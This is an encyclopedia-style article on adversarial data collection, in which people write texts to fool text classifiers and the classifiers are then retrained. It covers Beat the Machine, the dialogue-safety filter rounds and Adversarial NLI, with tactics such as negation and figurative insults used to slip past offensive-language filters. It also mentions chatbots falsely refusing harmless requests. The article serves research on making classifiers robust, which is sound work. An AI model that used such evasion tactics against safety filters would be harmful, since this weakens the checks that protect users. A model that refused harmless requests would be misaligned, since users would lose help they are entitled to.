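# Adversarial human-and-model-in-the-loop data collection against classifier shortcuts

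## Shortcuts, two kinds of error and the collection loop

Adversarial human-and-model-in-the-loop data collection is a way of gathering training data for text classifiers, the programs that sort emails into spam and not spam, or comments into hateful and harmless. People write texts to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. Other people check that the answer was wrong, the developers retrain the classifier with the checked texts added to its training data, and the process repeats with the retrained classifier. The first paid contests of this kind date from 2011. Later ones covered tests of reading and logic, hate speech filters and chatbots.

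The method is a response to shortcuts, which are surface features, such as a slur or the word "kill", that a model uses in place of the meaning because the two occurred together in its training data. Texts that have the feature without the meaning, or the meaning without the feature, can be rare in ordinary data, but a person trying to fool the model can write them on demand.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

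A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Developers usually build one with supervised learning, in which people label example texts and an algorithm learns from them how to label new ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). They seldom write the rules by hand. The simplest algorithms treat a text as a "bag of words", ignoring word order and keeping only the word counts.

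The textbook works through a small example with five film reviews, three negative and two positive. The word "no" occurs in one of the negative reviews ("no surprises and very few laughs") and in neither of the positive ones. The algorithm adds one to every count so that a word absent from one label's reviews doesn't get a probability of zero. This gives "no" a probability of 2/34 in negative reviews and 1/29 in positive ones. To label a new review, the algorithm multiplies the share of training reviews that carry each label by that label's probabilities for the words in the new review, and picks the label with the larger product. It correctly labels "predictable with no fun" negative, but it would also label "no dull moments" negative, though it is praise. The algorithm ignores "dull" and "moments" because neither occurs in the five reviews, so the result depends only on "no". The product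 is 3/5 × 2/34, or 0.035, for negative and 2/5 × 1/29, or 0.014, for positive.

Larger models can take context into account, but training does little to make them do so when a single word already predicts the label. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, encountered this problem at Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google. They trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments and in 0.5 percent of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, somewhat more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

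The same thing happens in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset, researchers showed paid workers a short passage and asked them to write one sentence for each label. One passage describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a passage, and many workers used negation this way. As a result, words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of the label "contradiction".

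Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well a classifier can do by exploiting such habits. They trained a simple word-count model on the workers' sentences without the passages, which are needed to do the task properly. It still chose the right label for 67 percent of the SNLI test set, where always guessing the most common label scores 34 percent. The best of three full NLI models, which did get the passages, scored 93.4 percent on the test examples that the word-count model had labeled correctly and 72.7 percent on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the remaining examples are harder, but it is what one would expect if the full models relied on the same words.

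A classifier that relies on the cue can make errors when the cue appears under another label. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples in MultiNLI, a second large dataset, are entailments with a negation word. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral examples with negation.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why with a little algebra. They start from an ideal two-label task in which a given word is equally common under both labels. A collector then draws examples, and each time the word appears with the label that the collector does not expect, throws the example away with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the expected label becomes

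1 / (2 − *r*).

The share is one half with no bias, two thirds at *r* = 0.5, and 1 at *r* = 1. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only estimates the skewed share more precisely, without reducing the skew.

The ideal task is strict. In real film reviews, as Gardner and colleagues grant, "amazing" does correlate with praise, and a system that only has to sort reviews benefits from using that correlation. A content filter can likewise use "kill" as evidence, and the harm comes from treating such a word as decisive.

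### Missed harms and false alarms

A classifier that looks for harmful text can make two kinds of mistake. A missed harm is a harmful text that it passes as harmless (a false negative, in the usual jargon). A false alarm is a harmless text that it marks as harmful (a false positive). Suppose that annotators, the people who write and label the texts, enter 200 messages into a system and the classifier sorts them like this:

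| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 60 | 40 (missed harms) | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 20 (false alarms) | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. False alarms lower precision, and missed harms lower recall. A classifier can easily achieve one at the expense of the other. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) points out that a filter that flagged every German tweet containing *Flüchtling* ("refugee") would have high recall but low precision, since many people mention refugees without any hatred. The F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67 percent for this table.

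The model error rate is the share of the annotators' entries that the classifier gets wrong. If it gets 60 out of 200 wrong, the rate is 30 percent. The rate depends on the annotators as well as the classifier. It can fall because the classifier has improved or because the annotators have grown tired, and it can stay steady while the classifier improves if the annotators are also getting better at fooling it.

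Precision also depends on how common harm is. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier with the same error rates, missing 40 percent of harmful messages and flagging 20 percent of harmless ones, catches 60 harmful messages and raises 1,980 false alarms. Recall is still 60 percent, but precision drops to about 3 percent. A real filter should do better, because ordinary messages are easier to judge than ones written to fool a model. But where harm is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

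Two filters with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. One of their test sets was ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about minorities, which they balanced between hateful and harmless. Google's moderation service classified 62.7 percent of the statements correctly, and Jigsaw's Perspective 61.6 percent. But Google's service flagged 39.1 percent of the harmless statements and missed 35.5 percent of the hateful ones, while Perspective flagged 1.2 percent and missed 75.4 percent. Part of such a difference can come from the threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. Lowering it catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

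A chatbot makes the same type of decision when it refuses a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as sorting prompts into safe ones, which the model should answer, and unsafe ones, which it should refuse. A false refusal (the refusal of a harmless request) is therefore the chatbot's counterpart of a false alarm. The comparison is looser for models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which are trained on whether their answers are safe and can take a middle course, giving general guidance without the dangerous detail.

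### The five steps of the loop

The target model is the model that annotators try to fool, and a round is one cycle of attacking, checking and retraining. Details differ between projects, but the loop runs as follows.

1. The developers train a classifier on whatever labelled data they have. This is the first target model.
2. Annotators attack it. They write texts whose correct label they know, and the system shows them at once how the model has labelled each one. In *Adversarial NLI*, the best-known use of the loop, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) displayed the probability that the model gave to each label. A writer who had failed could adjust the sentence and try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times after that.
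3. Other people verify the entries that fooled the model. Without this step a writer could "win" simply by giving a text the wrong label. Nie and colleagues showed each such entry to two verifiers and called in a third when those two disagreed. If the verifiers could not settle on a label with the writer or with one another, the entry went in the bin.
4. The developers add the new entries to the training data and retrain the classifier. They usually hold some verified entries back as a test set.
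5. The retrained classifier becomes the next target model, and the annotators start again.

The live feedback in step 2 distinguishes this method from asking people for difficult examples. An annotator who changes one word and sees the model's confidence drop can exploit the same weakness in further edits. Texts written this way are called adversarial data, while those written for the same task without a model to fool are called standard data.

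The loop doesn't specify which errors annotators should look for. In one-sided collection they look for only one kind, such as harmful messages the classifier misses, while in two-sided collection they look for both. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used two-sided collection for hate speech. Some projects also ask for contrast examples, which are copies of an entry changed as little as possible to flip the correct label.

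### What a round repairs

A small example shows why the choice between one side and two matters. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training messages, 100 contain the word "kill", and 90 of those are harmful. Of the other 900, 10 are harmful. A classifier that relied only on this word would flag every message containing it and pass the rest, which would produce 10 false alarms and miss 10 harmful messages.

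Now the organisers run a one-sided round, paying annotators only for harmful messages that the classifier misses. Annotators notice that threats without the word "kill" get through, and they write 100 of them, such as "you won't wake up tomorrow". The developers add these to the training data. Then they run a second round to collect false alarms and add 100 harmless messages that contain the word, such as "this heat will kill me".

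| Training data | Harmful share of messages with "kill" | Harmful share of messages without it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |
| After adding 100 harmful messages without "kill" | 90 of 100 (90%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
| After also adding 100 harmless messages with "kill" | 90 of 200 (45%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

The first round changes only the right-hand column. The absence of "kill" is now weaker evidence that a message is harmless, and the new threats give the model other wording to learn from. But a message with "kill" in it is as suspect as before, and the complaint about the heat is still flagged as a threat. Only the harmless additions lower the share of threats among messages with "kill". A round corrects the kind of error it targets but not the other kind, which it may even make slightly worse, because the rise from 1.1 to 11 percent also makes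 the model more likely to flag the 890 harmless messages without "kill".

A real model weighs many features in combination, so the table shows a mechanism but doesn't predict a score. It also shows why the other features matter. At 45 percent, a classifier that could use only this word would stop flagging it and miss 90 real threats.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) deleted 25 identity words, including "black" and "muslim", from the training and test texts of a hate speech classifier. They tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained such words but no hate speech outside quotations. The deletion reduced the share of these articles that the classifier flagged from about 22 to 10 percent. Average recall on posts from the social network Gab also fell, from 67 to 60 percent, though it varied widely between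 training runs.

Adding harmless examples works better than removing the word. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to their 127,820 comments, choosing passages that contained the identity words most skewed towards toxic comments. These passages served the same purpose as the data in the last row of the table, although no one was attacking a model. The researchers measured how much the false alarm rate for each identity word differed from the overall rate, and the total of these gaps fell by 29 percent. The matching total for missed harms fell by 16 percent. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead improved neither total.

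Chatbots seem to respond the same way. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that 248 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones in the training data cut false refusals more than about 22,000 generic harmless examples did, though the chatbots also answered a few more harmful requests.

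## 2011 to 2019: Paying people to beat a filter

In 2011, *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, described the first paid contest against a text classifier. The game paid people for finding web pages that a classifier put in the wrong category. One classifier looked for hate speech and another for adult content, to keep companies' advertisements off such pages. Players also found many harmless pages that a classifier had wrongly flagged, although the organisers were hoping for something else.

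In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk on the same work, Ipeirotis (2011) listed other concerns advertisers had. An airline did not want its ads on pages about crashes, and a fast-food chain did not want its ads on pages about obesity or diabetes. The filters had to be ready within days, so the team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could label 2,500 websites an hour for $12, while a student intern labelled 200 an hour for $15.

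The team also asked workers to find examples of rare kinds of page. This worked for a while, but then the new pages began to resemble the ones already collected. The classifier did very well in tests on this data but failed on pages unlike anything in it.

Attenberg and colleagues call such failures "unknown unknowns" when the classifier is highly confident of its wrong answer. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate the term with photographs. A model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats can tell them apart by colour alone, and it will then confidently label a white dog a cat. Shortcuts can easily cause such errors because the model learns to rely confidently on a cue that never failed in the training data. The usual way to choose new examples for labelling is to pick those the model is least certain about, which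 leaves out the white dogs.

### Why a random sample finds so few missed pages

When a filter passes a hate page as harmless, the firm may never find out unless somebody searches for such pages. With some other systems, firms hear about mistakes without looking for them. If a bank's fraud detector misses a stolen card, for example, the customer will eventually complain.

Attenberg and colleagues work through an example to show how slow that search can be. They suppose that 0.1 percent of web pages contain hate speech and that the classifier is right about 95 percent of hateful pages and 95 percent of harmless ones. (The paper has "95% error rate", an obvious slip.) In a random sample of 20,000 pages, the expected result is:

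| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate pages | 19 | 1 (missed harm) | 20 |
| Harmless pages | 999 (false alarms) | 18,981 | 19,980 |

Someone who inspected all 20,000 pages would find one missed hate page and about 1,000 false alarms. The false alarms are easy to find because they make up 98 percent of the flagged pages. The missed page is one of 18,982 that the classifier did not flag, so skipping the flagged pages would hardly shorten the search. Attenberg and colleagues add that the true share of hate speech on the web is far below 0.1 percent, which makes missed pages even harder to find.

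### Four versions of the game

In the first version of the game, players recruited on Mechanical Turk submitted URLs of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five URLs and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misclassified. Other people, whom the researchers had trained and trusted, decided what each page contained. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, and in the meantime the players did not know whether they were playing well.

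In the second version, as soon as a player entered an address, the system displayed the classifier's label and asked whether it was correct. A player who disagreed could submit the page and receive provisional points, which turned into money once a judge confirmed the error.

Players now knew what worked, and they mostly submitted false alarms, which were harmless pages that the classifier had labeled "hate speech". The researchers had wanted hate pages that the classifier missed, but both kinds of error earned the same bonus, and false alarms were much easier to find. As the table above shows, a player looking for a missed hate page had to find a hate page first, and then it had to be one of the few that the classifier got wrong. Some players also cheated by entering random addresses and always insisting that the classifier was wrong, hoping a judge would agree.

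The third version split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and in the other, they looked for harmless pages that it flagged. The split made the instructions easier to understand and some of the cheating pointless. If the task was to find missed hate pages, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier had clearly labelled as hateful.

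The collection was still formally two-sided. But the paper calls a hate page that passes as harmless "the severe error", because a single ad on such a page can damage a company's reputation. In his talk, Ipeirotis used only the search for missed hate pages as an example of the game.

The fourth version changed the bonus so that it grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error made with nearly complete confidence earned up to 1,000 points, worth 50 cents. Players also received a little for a page that the classifier had labelled correctly but with only 60 percent confidence.

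Ipeirotis described how players who had discovered a weakness kept exploiting it, for instance by submitting pornography in one language after another. The team therefore gave the highest reward for confident errors it had not expected, and a lower reward for kinds it already knew about.

### What the players found

The researchers compared the game with the standard way of checking a classifier, in which people inspect a sample of its decisions. A random sample would have contained almost no errors, so they used a stratified one. To over-represent doubtful cases, they divided the confidence scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each.

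| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among players' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

The paper doesn't give the number of pages behind these percentages, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance, particularly for adult content. The percentages also depend on how the pages were sampled. As Attenberg and colleagues point out, inspectors could have found more errors by looking only at pages the classifier was unsure about, but those errors would all have been the familiar, low-confidence kind.

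The more important difference is the type of error. In a quarter of the errors players found, the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100 percent confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample were close calls.

These confident errors also had something in common. The researchers trained a new model only on pages from the game to separate the missed harms from the false alarms, and it did this well on pages held back from training. If the errors had been unrelated, the model would have had little to learn. However, it did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the players' errors, so the two methods were finding different weaknesses.

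*Beat the Machine* leaves the obvious next step, retraining the original classifier with the players' pages, for later work. It warns that giving too much weight to a model's biggest mistakes can ruin it, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data. It also mentions boosting, a successful training method that does give extra weight to such mistakes. Ipeirotis told the workshop that the team had been unable to add the errors to the existing classifier "without degrading performance". His slides don't include the size of the drop or the measure used. Of the five steps in the loop, *Beat the Machine* had an attack with live feedback and a verification step, but no successful retraining and so no second round.

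Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to do without the players. Their algorithm takes the examples a model has labelled with high confidence and sorts them into groups with similar features. A person gives the true label of one example from each group, and the algorithm then draws more from the groups where errors have turned up, while still occasionally sampling the others. This works only if errors cluster, and the algorithm can only choose among examples already collected.

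Ipeirotis argued in a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science that models treat the data at hand as the whole world, while people can think of cases that are missing from it. By then the team was asking financial analysts to come up with forms of misconduct that a detection system had not yet caught.

A later contest at Google, described in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021), invited participants to search a public collection of photographs for pictures that models labelled wrongly. From the start, the contest awarded points both when the models gave a picture a label that didn't fit and when they failed to give it one that did.

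### Contests between builders and breakers

The missing repair step came from computer security. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues ran three programming contests in 2015, with 116 teams in total, and reported the results in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016). Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. First, teams wrote software to a given specification, such as a pair of programs that simulated a cash machine and its bank. Then rival teams studied the code and submitted test cases that made it fail. A security hole earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Finally, the builders repaired their programs.

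In these contests, the organisers could check bug reports automatically. Their system ran each test case on a reference program known to work and on the program under attack, and accepted the report only if the reference program passed and the other failed. In the spring 2015 contest, it automatically rejected 15,314 of 24,796 test cases. A contest about language needs people to do the checking, because no reference program can decide whether a sentence is hateful.

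The repair phase also showed how many separate flaws there were. In the same contest, builders dealt with 2,252 test cases through 375 fixes, an average of six per fix. A programmer can see when one change fixes several test cases, but retraining a classifier doesn't show which failures share a flaw. It can also change the model's answers to texts unrelated to the attack.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, brought the idea to language processing, but without the repair phase. The main task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Four teams of breakers slightly altered real sentences. A breaker could change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a system would treat "mad" as a negative word. The original and altered sentences formed a pair much like an entry and its contrast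 example, except that the correct label did not have to flip.

A pair "broke" a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Each of the six systems broke on 24 to 29 percent of the pairs. One team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" in a scathing sentence, which made it mildly favourable, and all six systems still labelled it negative. The two teams that planned their edits around features of language, such as sarcasm and comparison, scored 31 and 29 points. Two teams that automatically generated most of their changes scored 19 and 7.

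The breakers also supplied the correct labels, and nobody had to confirm them before scoring. Ettinger and colleagues later found some of them questionable and recommended that outsiders check the labels in future contests.

In *Mastering the Dungeon*, a study from Facebook's AI research group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) paid bonuses to the workers whose examples trained the best models. Workers taught a virtual dragon to follow commands in a text adventure game. In each of five rounds, 30 workers wrote example commands with the actions the dragon should take, and the system showed them whether the current model already got an example right. It then trained a separate model on each worker's examples, together with everything collected in earlier rounds, and tested it on the other workers' examples to decide who earned a bonus.

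This removes an incentive problem in *Beat the Machine*, where a bizarre page could earn the full 50 cents even if a classifier could learn nothing useful from it. In the dragon game, an example that taught the model nothing didn't raise its author's score. For the same total pay, models trained this way did better than models trained on examples the researchers bought at a fixed price. But the method needs a new model for every worker in every round, and most later projects kept to the simpler rule of rewarding people for fooling one shared model.

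### Three rounds against an offensive language filter

Two years later, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, from the same Facebook group, combined these ideas in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They paid workers to attack a filter for offensive messages, retrained the filter and repeated the contest. They credit the contests of Ruef and Ettinger and note the similarity to the dragon game, but they do not cite *Beat the Machine*, so the idea of paying online workers to beat a content filter may well have arisen twice.

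The researchers were thinking about conversations. Internet trolls adapt to the filters they encounter, and Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after users got it to produce offensive messages. The group later applied the method to chatbots themselves.

The first target model was BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large body of text. Dinan and colleagues trained it further on 114,656 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them offensive. On test comments from the same source, it scored an F1 of 83.4 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for a simpler classifier that averaged numerical representations of the words in a message.

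The researchers asked workers only for messages that the workers considered offensive but the filter would mark as safe. To avoid imposing a detailed definition, they described a safe message as one that would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Half the time they also suggested a topic, such as bowling, Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, to get a wider variety of messages.

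Workers could earn up to five points in a session and had two tries for each point. The points had no cash value. After 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the filter on the Wikipedia comments and all the messages collected so far, then started the next round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one.

A control group of workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no filter to beat, which gave the researchers a standard dataset the same size as the adversarial one.

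A classifier also needs harmless examples, and no one in either group wrote any. Dinan and colleagues took them from ConvAI2, a collection of friendly conversations in which two strangers talk about their interests, and two people confirmed that each utterance was safe. The paper reports that the offensive messages were clearly offensive but doesn't describe a similar check of them by other people. The researchers added nine harmless utterances for every offensive message to match the proportions in the Wikipedia data. This gave each group 27,000 examples of harmless small talk, none of it written to resemble an insult.

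### How the attacks changed

The work became harder from round to round. The table also includes a later round in which workers replied to a conversation.

| | Control group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker score (out of 5) | – | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages with profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Messages with the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
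| Average length in characters | 48.6 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.6 |

The original filter stayed the same and labelled every message, so it helps to show whether the scores fell because the filters improved or because the workers tired. It passed 74 percent of the messages that workers tried in the first round, 76 percent in the second and 83 percent in the third, which means the workers' messages remained at least as good at fooling it. The retrained filters passed only 32 percent in the second round and 19 percent in the third, so the drop in the scores came from the retraining. Workers had to beat both filters at once, but this made almost no difference because the original one caught fewer than 1 percent of the messages that the newer one let through.

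Most of the decline in profanity happened immediately, because the original filter already recognised swear words and workers who wanted points had to avoid them from the start. To see what they used instead, the researchers had people compare 100 messages from the first round with 100 from the control group, without knowing which was which. Figurative language appeared in 19 of the adversarial messages and 11 of the control messages, negation in 23 and 12, and content that required knowledge of the world in 14 and 8. One worker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. The targets also shifted, with bullying falling from 60 messages to 28 and attacks on protected groups, such as religious or ethnic ones, rising from 16 to 25.

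For the conversation round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a ConvAI2 chat and asked for an offensive reply that would get past both the original filter and the one trained on all three rounds. In one chat, the first speaker said they cook only occasionally and prefer to read, and the worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count. Other replies may be harmless alone but cruel in context, such as an encouraging "yes" to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. A filter given only the reply cannot detect these cases, however much data it was trained on.

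Workers found this easier, and their average score went back up to 2.89. According to the paper's appendix, however, 77 percent of messages got past both filters, which should produce a score of about 4.7 with two tries per point. The same calculation roughly matches the reported score for each of the first three rounds, so one of the two figures for the conversation round is probably wrong.

The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies and trained new filters on them. A BERT model that received the conversation and the reply as separate segments had an F1 score of 66.4 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for the same design without the conversation. The simple word-averaging classifier's score fell from 37.1 to 23.6 percent when it was given the conversation, presumably because it mixed the harmless words of the chat with those of the reply.

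### More insults caught, more false alarms

The adversarial data clearly helped against further attacks of the same type. Dinan and colleagues had held back 100 offensive messages from each round for testing. Of the 100 from the third round, the filter trained on all three rounds caught 50 and the control filter caught 8. Workers had not written these messages to fool either filter, although the adversarially trained one had the advantage of training on other messages from the same round. The control filter did better on offensive messages from the control group, with an F1 score of 88.0 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for the adversarially trained filter.

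The filter did worse on ordinary Wikipedia comments, where its F1 score fell from 83.4 percent originally to 78.0 percent after three rounds. Dinan and colleagues report only this score in the main text, where they remark that the newer models are "not far behind". The appendix shows that recall rose from 81.5 to 86.1 percent while precision fell from 85.3 to 71.4 percent.

These percentages are easier to judge as numbers of comments. Out of 1,000 offensive comments, a filter catches 1,000 × recall, and the false alarms that come with them number

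caught × (1 / precision − 1).

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Caught per 1,000 offensive comments | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3% | 81.5% | 815 | 141 |
| Control, 3,000 standard messages | 82.2% | 82.0% | 820 | 178 |
| Adversarial, after round 1 | 78.6% | 84.3% | 843 | 230 |
| Adversarial, after round 2 | 73.3% | 85.4% | 854 | 311 |
| Adversarial, after round 3 | 71.4% | 86.1% | 861 | 346 |

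Three adversarial rounds helped the filter catch about 45 more of every 1,000 offensive comments. But it also flagged about 205 more of the roughly 9,000 harmless comments that accompanied them, or between four and five for each additional catch. The share of harmless comments flagged rose from roughly 1.6 to 3.8 percent. That may be acceptable in a chatbot that can change the subject, but on a discussion forum it would send moderators more than twice as many harmless comments.

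The study was not designed to find the cause. The small talk cannot be the whole explanation, because the control filter was trained on the same number of similar harmless examples and lost much less precision. The adversarial messages may have trained the filter to treat plain words without profanity as potentially offensive, and the training data contained no similar harmless messages to counteract this. The first round of the "kill" example has the same side effect on a small scale.

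Another possibility is the threshold. After training each filter, the researchers adjusted its final bias, a constant that shifts all of its scores and so works like moving the threshold. They chose the value that gave the best F1 score on held-back messages like those the filter had trained on. Adversarial messages are hard to recognise and probably get low scores even from a retrained filter, so the best threshold for catching them may be low, which would also cause more false alarms on Wikipedia.

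The appendix offers some support for this. After 2,000 standard messages, the control filter had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 84.1 percent on the Wikipedia comments, almost the same as the adversarial filter after its first round. A filter could evidently reach that balance without adversarial data. With 3,000 messages, the control filter's scores moved back towards those of the original filter, while the adversarial filter continued to lose precision.

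The adversarial filter also raised more false alarms on small talk, even though both filters' training data included thousands of examples of it. In the test with the control group's messages, the final adversarial filter flagged 82 of 2,700 harmless utterances and the control filter flagged 26. Either a low threshold or attacks that closely resemble friendly conversation would explain this.

Comparing the filters' precision at thresholds that give the same recall on Wikipedia comments would show how much of the lost precision is due to the threshold, but the paper does not include that comparison. Dinan and colleagues also did not run a round in which workers looked for harmless messages that the filter flagged, which could have tested whether such messages restore precision.

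## 2019 to 2020: Adversarial NLI and the moving benchmark

Dinan and colleagues used the loop to improve a filter. Soon afterwards, two of them worked with Nie and colleagues to use it to build a benchmark (a shared test for comparing models) that would stay difficult. The result, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), contains about 169,000 natural language inference examples from three rounds.

### Benchmarks that wore out

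Models took around 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, an early benchmark of handwritten digits, and about seven years to surpass it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before researchers needed a harder replacement.

High scores could also be misleading. Gururangan and colleagues had found that even a word-count model could label most of SNLI without the passages, so a good score was weak evidence that a model had understood them.

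Nie and colleagues hoped that the loop would help with both problems. Examples that exploit a model's shortcuts make the test harder and are also useful for training. Once models master the test, the organisers can collect another round.

### From a passage to a test example

The researchers showed each Mechanical Turk worker a passage of several sentences and one of the three labels. The worker had to write a sentence, called the "hypothesis", that fit the label but that the target model would mislabel. The instructions described entailment as "definitely correct", contradiction as "definitely incorrect", and neutral as neither.

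One passage from the first round says that Macquarie University Hospital and the university's medical faculty "will integrate" clinical care, education and research. The worker, assigned the label entailment, wrote that the hospital had still not integrated the three, which follows from the passage if the integration lies in the future. The model predicted contradiction. The word "not" may well have misled it, since it was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, where negation strongly predicts that label.

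If the model had answered correctly, the worker could have tried again. Since it was wrong, the worker explained the mistake, noting that the institutions were joining forces but had not combined their systems yet. Two verifiers then also chose "entailment", which confirmed the example.

Sometimes the verifiers disagreed. In the second round, a worker wrote that melee weapons "are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", although the passage contrasted them with ranged weapons. One verifier agreed with the worker's intended label, contradiction, but another chose neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

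Nie and colleagues paid a bonus for every verified model error and raised the pay as the rounds became harder. What they did with an entry depended on the outcome:

| Outcome | Use |
|---|---|
| The target model chose the assigned label | Training only, without verification |
| The model was wrong and two verifiers agreed with the writer | Training, development or test set |
| The model was wrong, but two verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's | Training only |
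| The model was wrong and the verifiers reached no agreement | Discarded |

The development set is a second held-back set, which researchers use to adjust and compare models before the final test. Both held-back sets contain only verified model errors. Such errors make up only about a tenth of all examples collected, so most of the training data consists of entries that failed to fool the model and that nobody checked.

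Some workers wrote examples only for the test set. Their examples show whether a model has learned the task or just the habits of the people who wrote its training data.

The system assigned the labels, so workers could not concentrate on the easiest kind of error, whereas players of *Beat the Machine* had submitted mostly false alarms. The final test set has 1,070 entailments, 1,068 neutral examples and 1,062 contradictions. The training data is less even, with 42 percent neutral examples and 26 percent contradictions. A contest against a content filter could also assign labels, asking for a harmful text half the time and a harmless one the other half.

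### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
| Examples kept | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
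| Model errors before verification | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per verified error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

RoBERTa is a stronger variant of BERT, and FEVER is a dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence for or against them. From the second round on, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points. The system picked one at random for each turn so that workers could not exploit a quirk of a single copy.

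The error rate rose slightly in the third round because the new passages were more varied. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9 percent, and annotators needed an average of 7.4 tries to produce a verified model error.

The big drop between the first and second rounds cannot all be due to the loop, because the researchers also switched to a better model. RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, got 47.6 percent of the first round's test set right. BERT with the same training scored zero, because the test set consisted of examples it had misclassified.

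Workers also changed their methods. A linguist examined 500 development examples from each round and found reasoning about numbers, often dates and ages, in 38 percent of the first round's examples and 32 percent of the second's. It was much rarer in the third round, which drew fewer passages from Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates. The share of examples that depended on outside facts or further reasoning grew from 53 to 63 percent over the three rounds, and the share that depended on word meanings, such as synonyms, grew from 13 to 27 percent.

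### What the new data taught the models

BERT's scores are the easiest to follow from round to round because annotators tried to fool BERT only in the first. With three balanced labels, random guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
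| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

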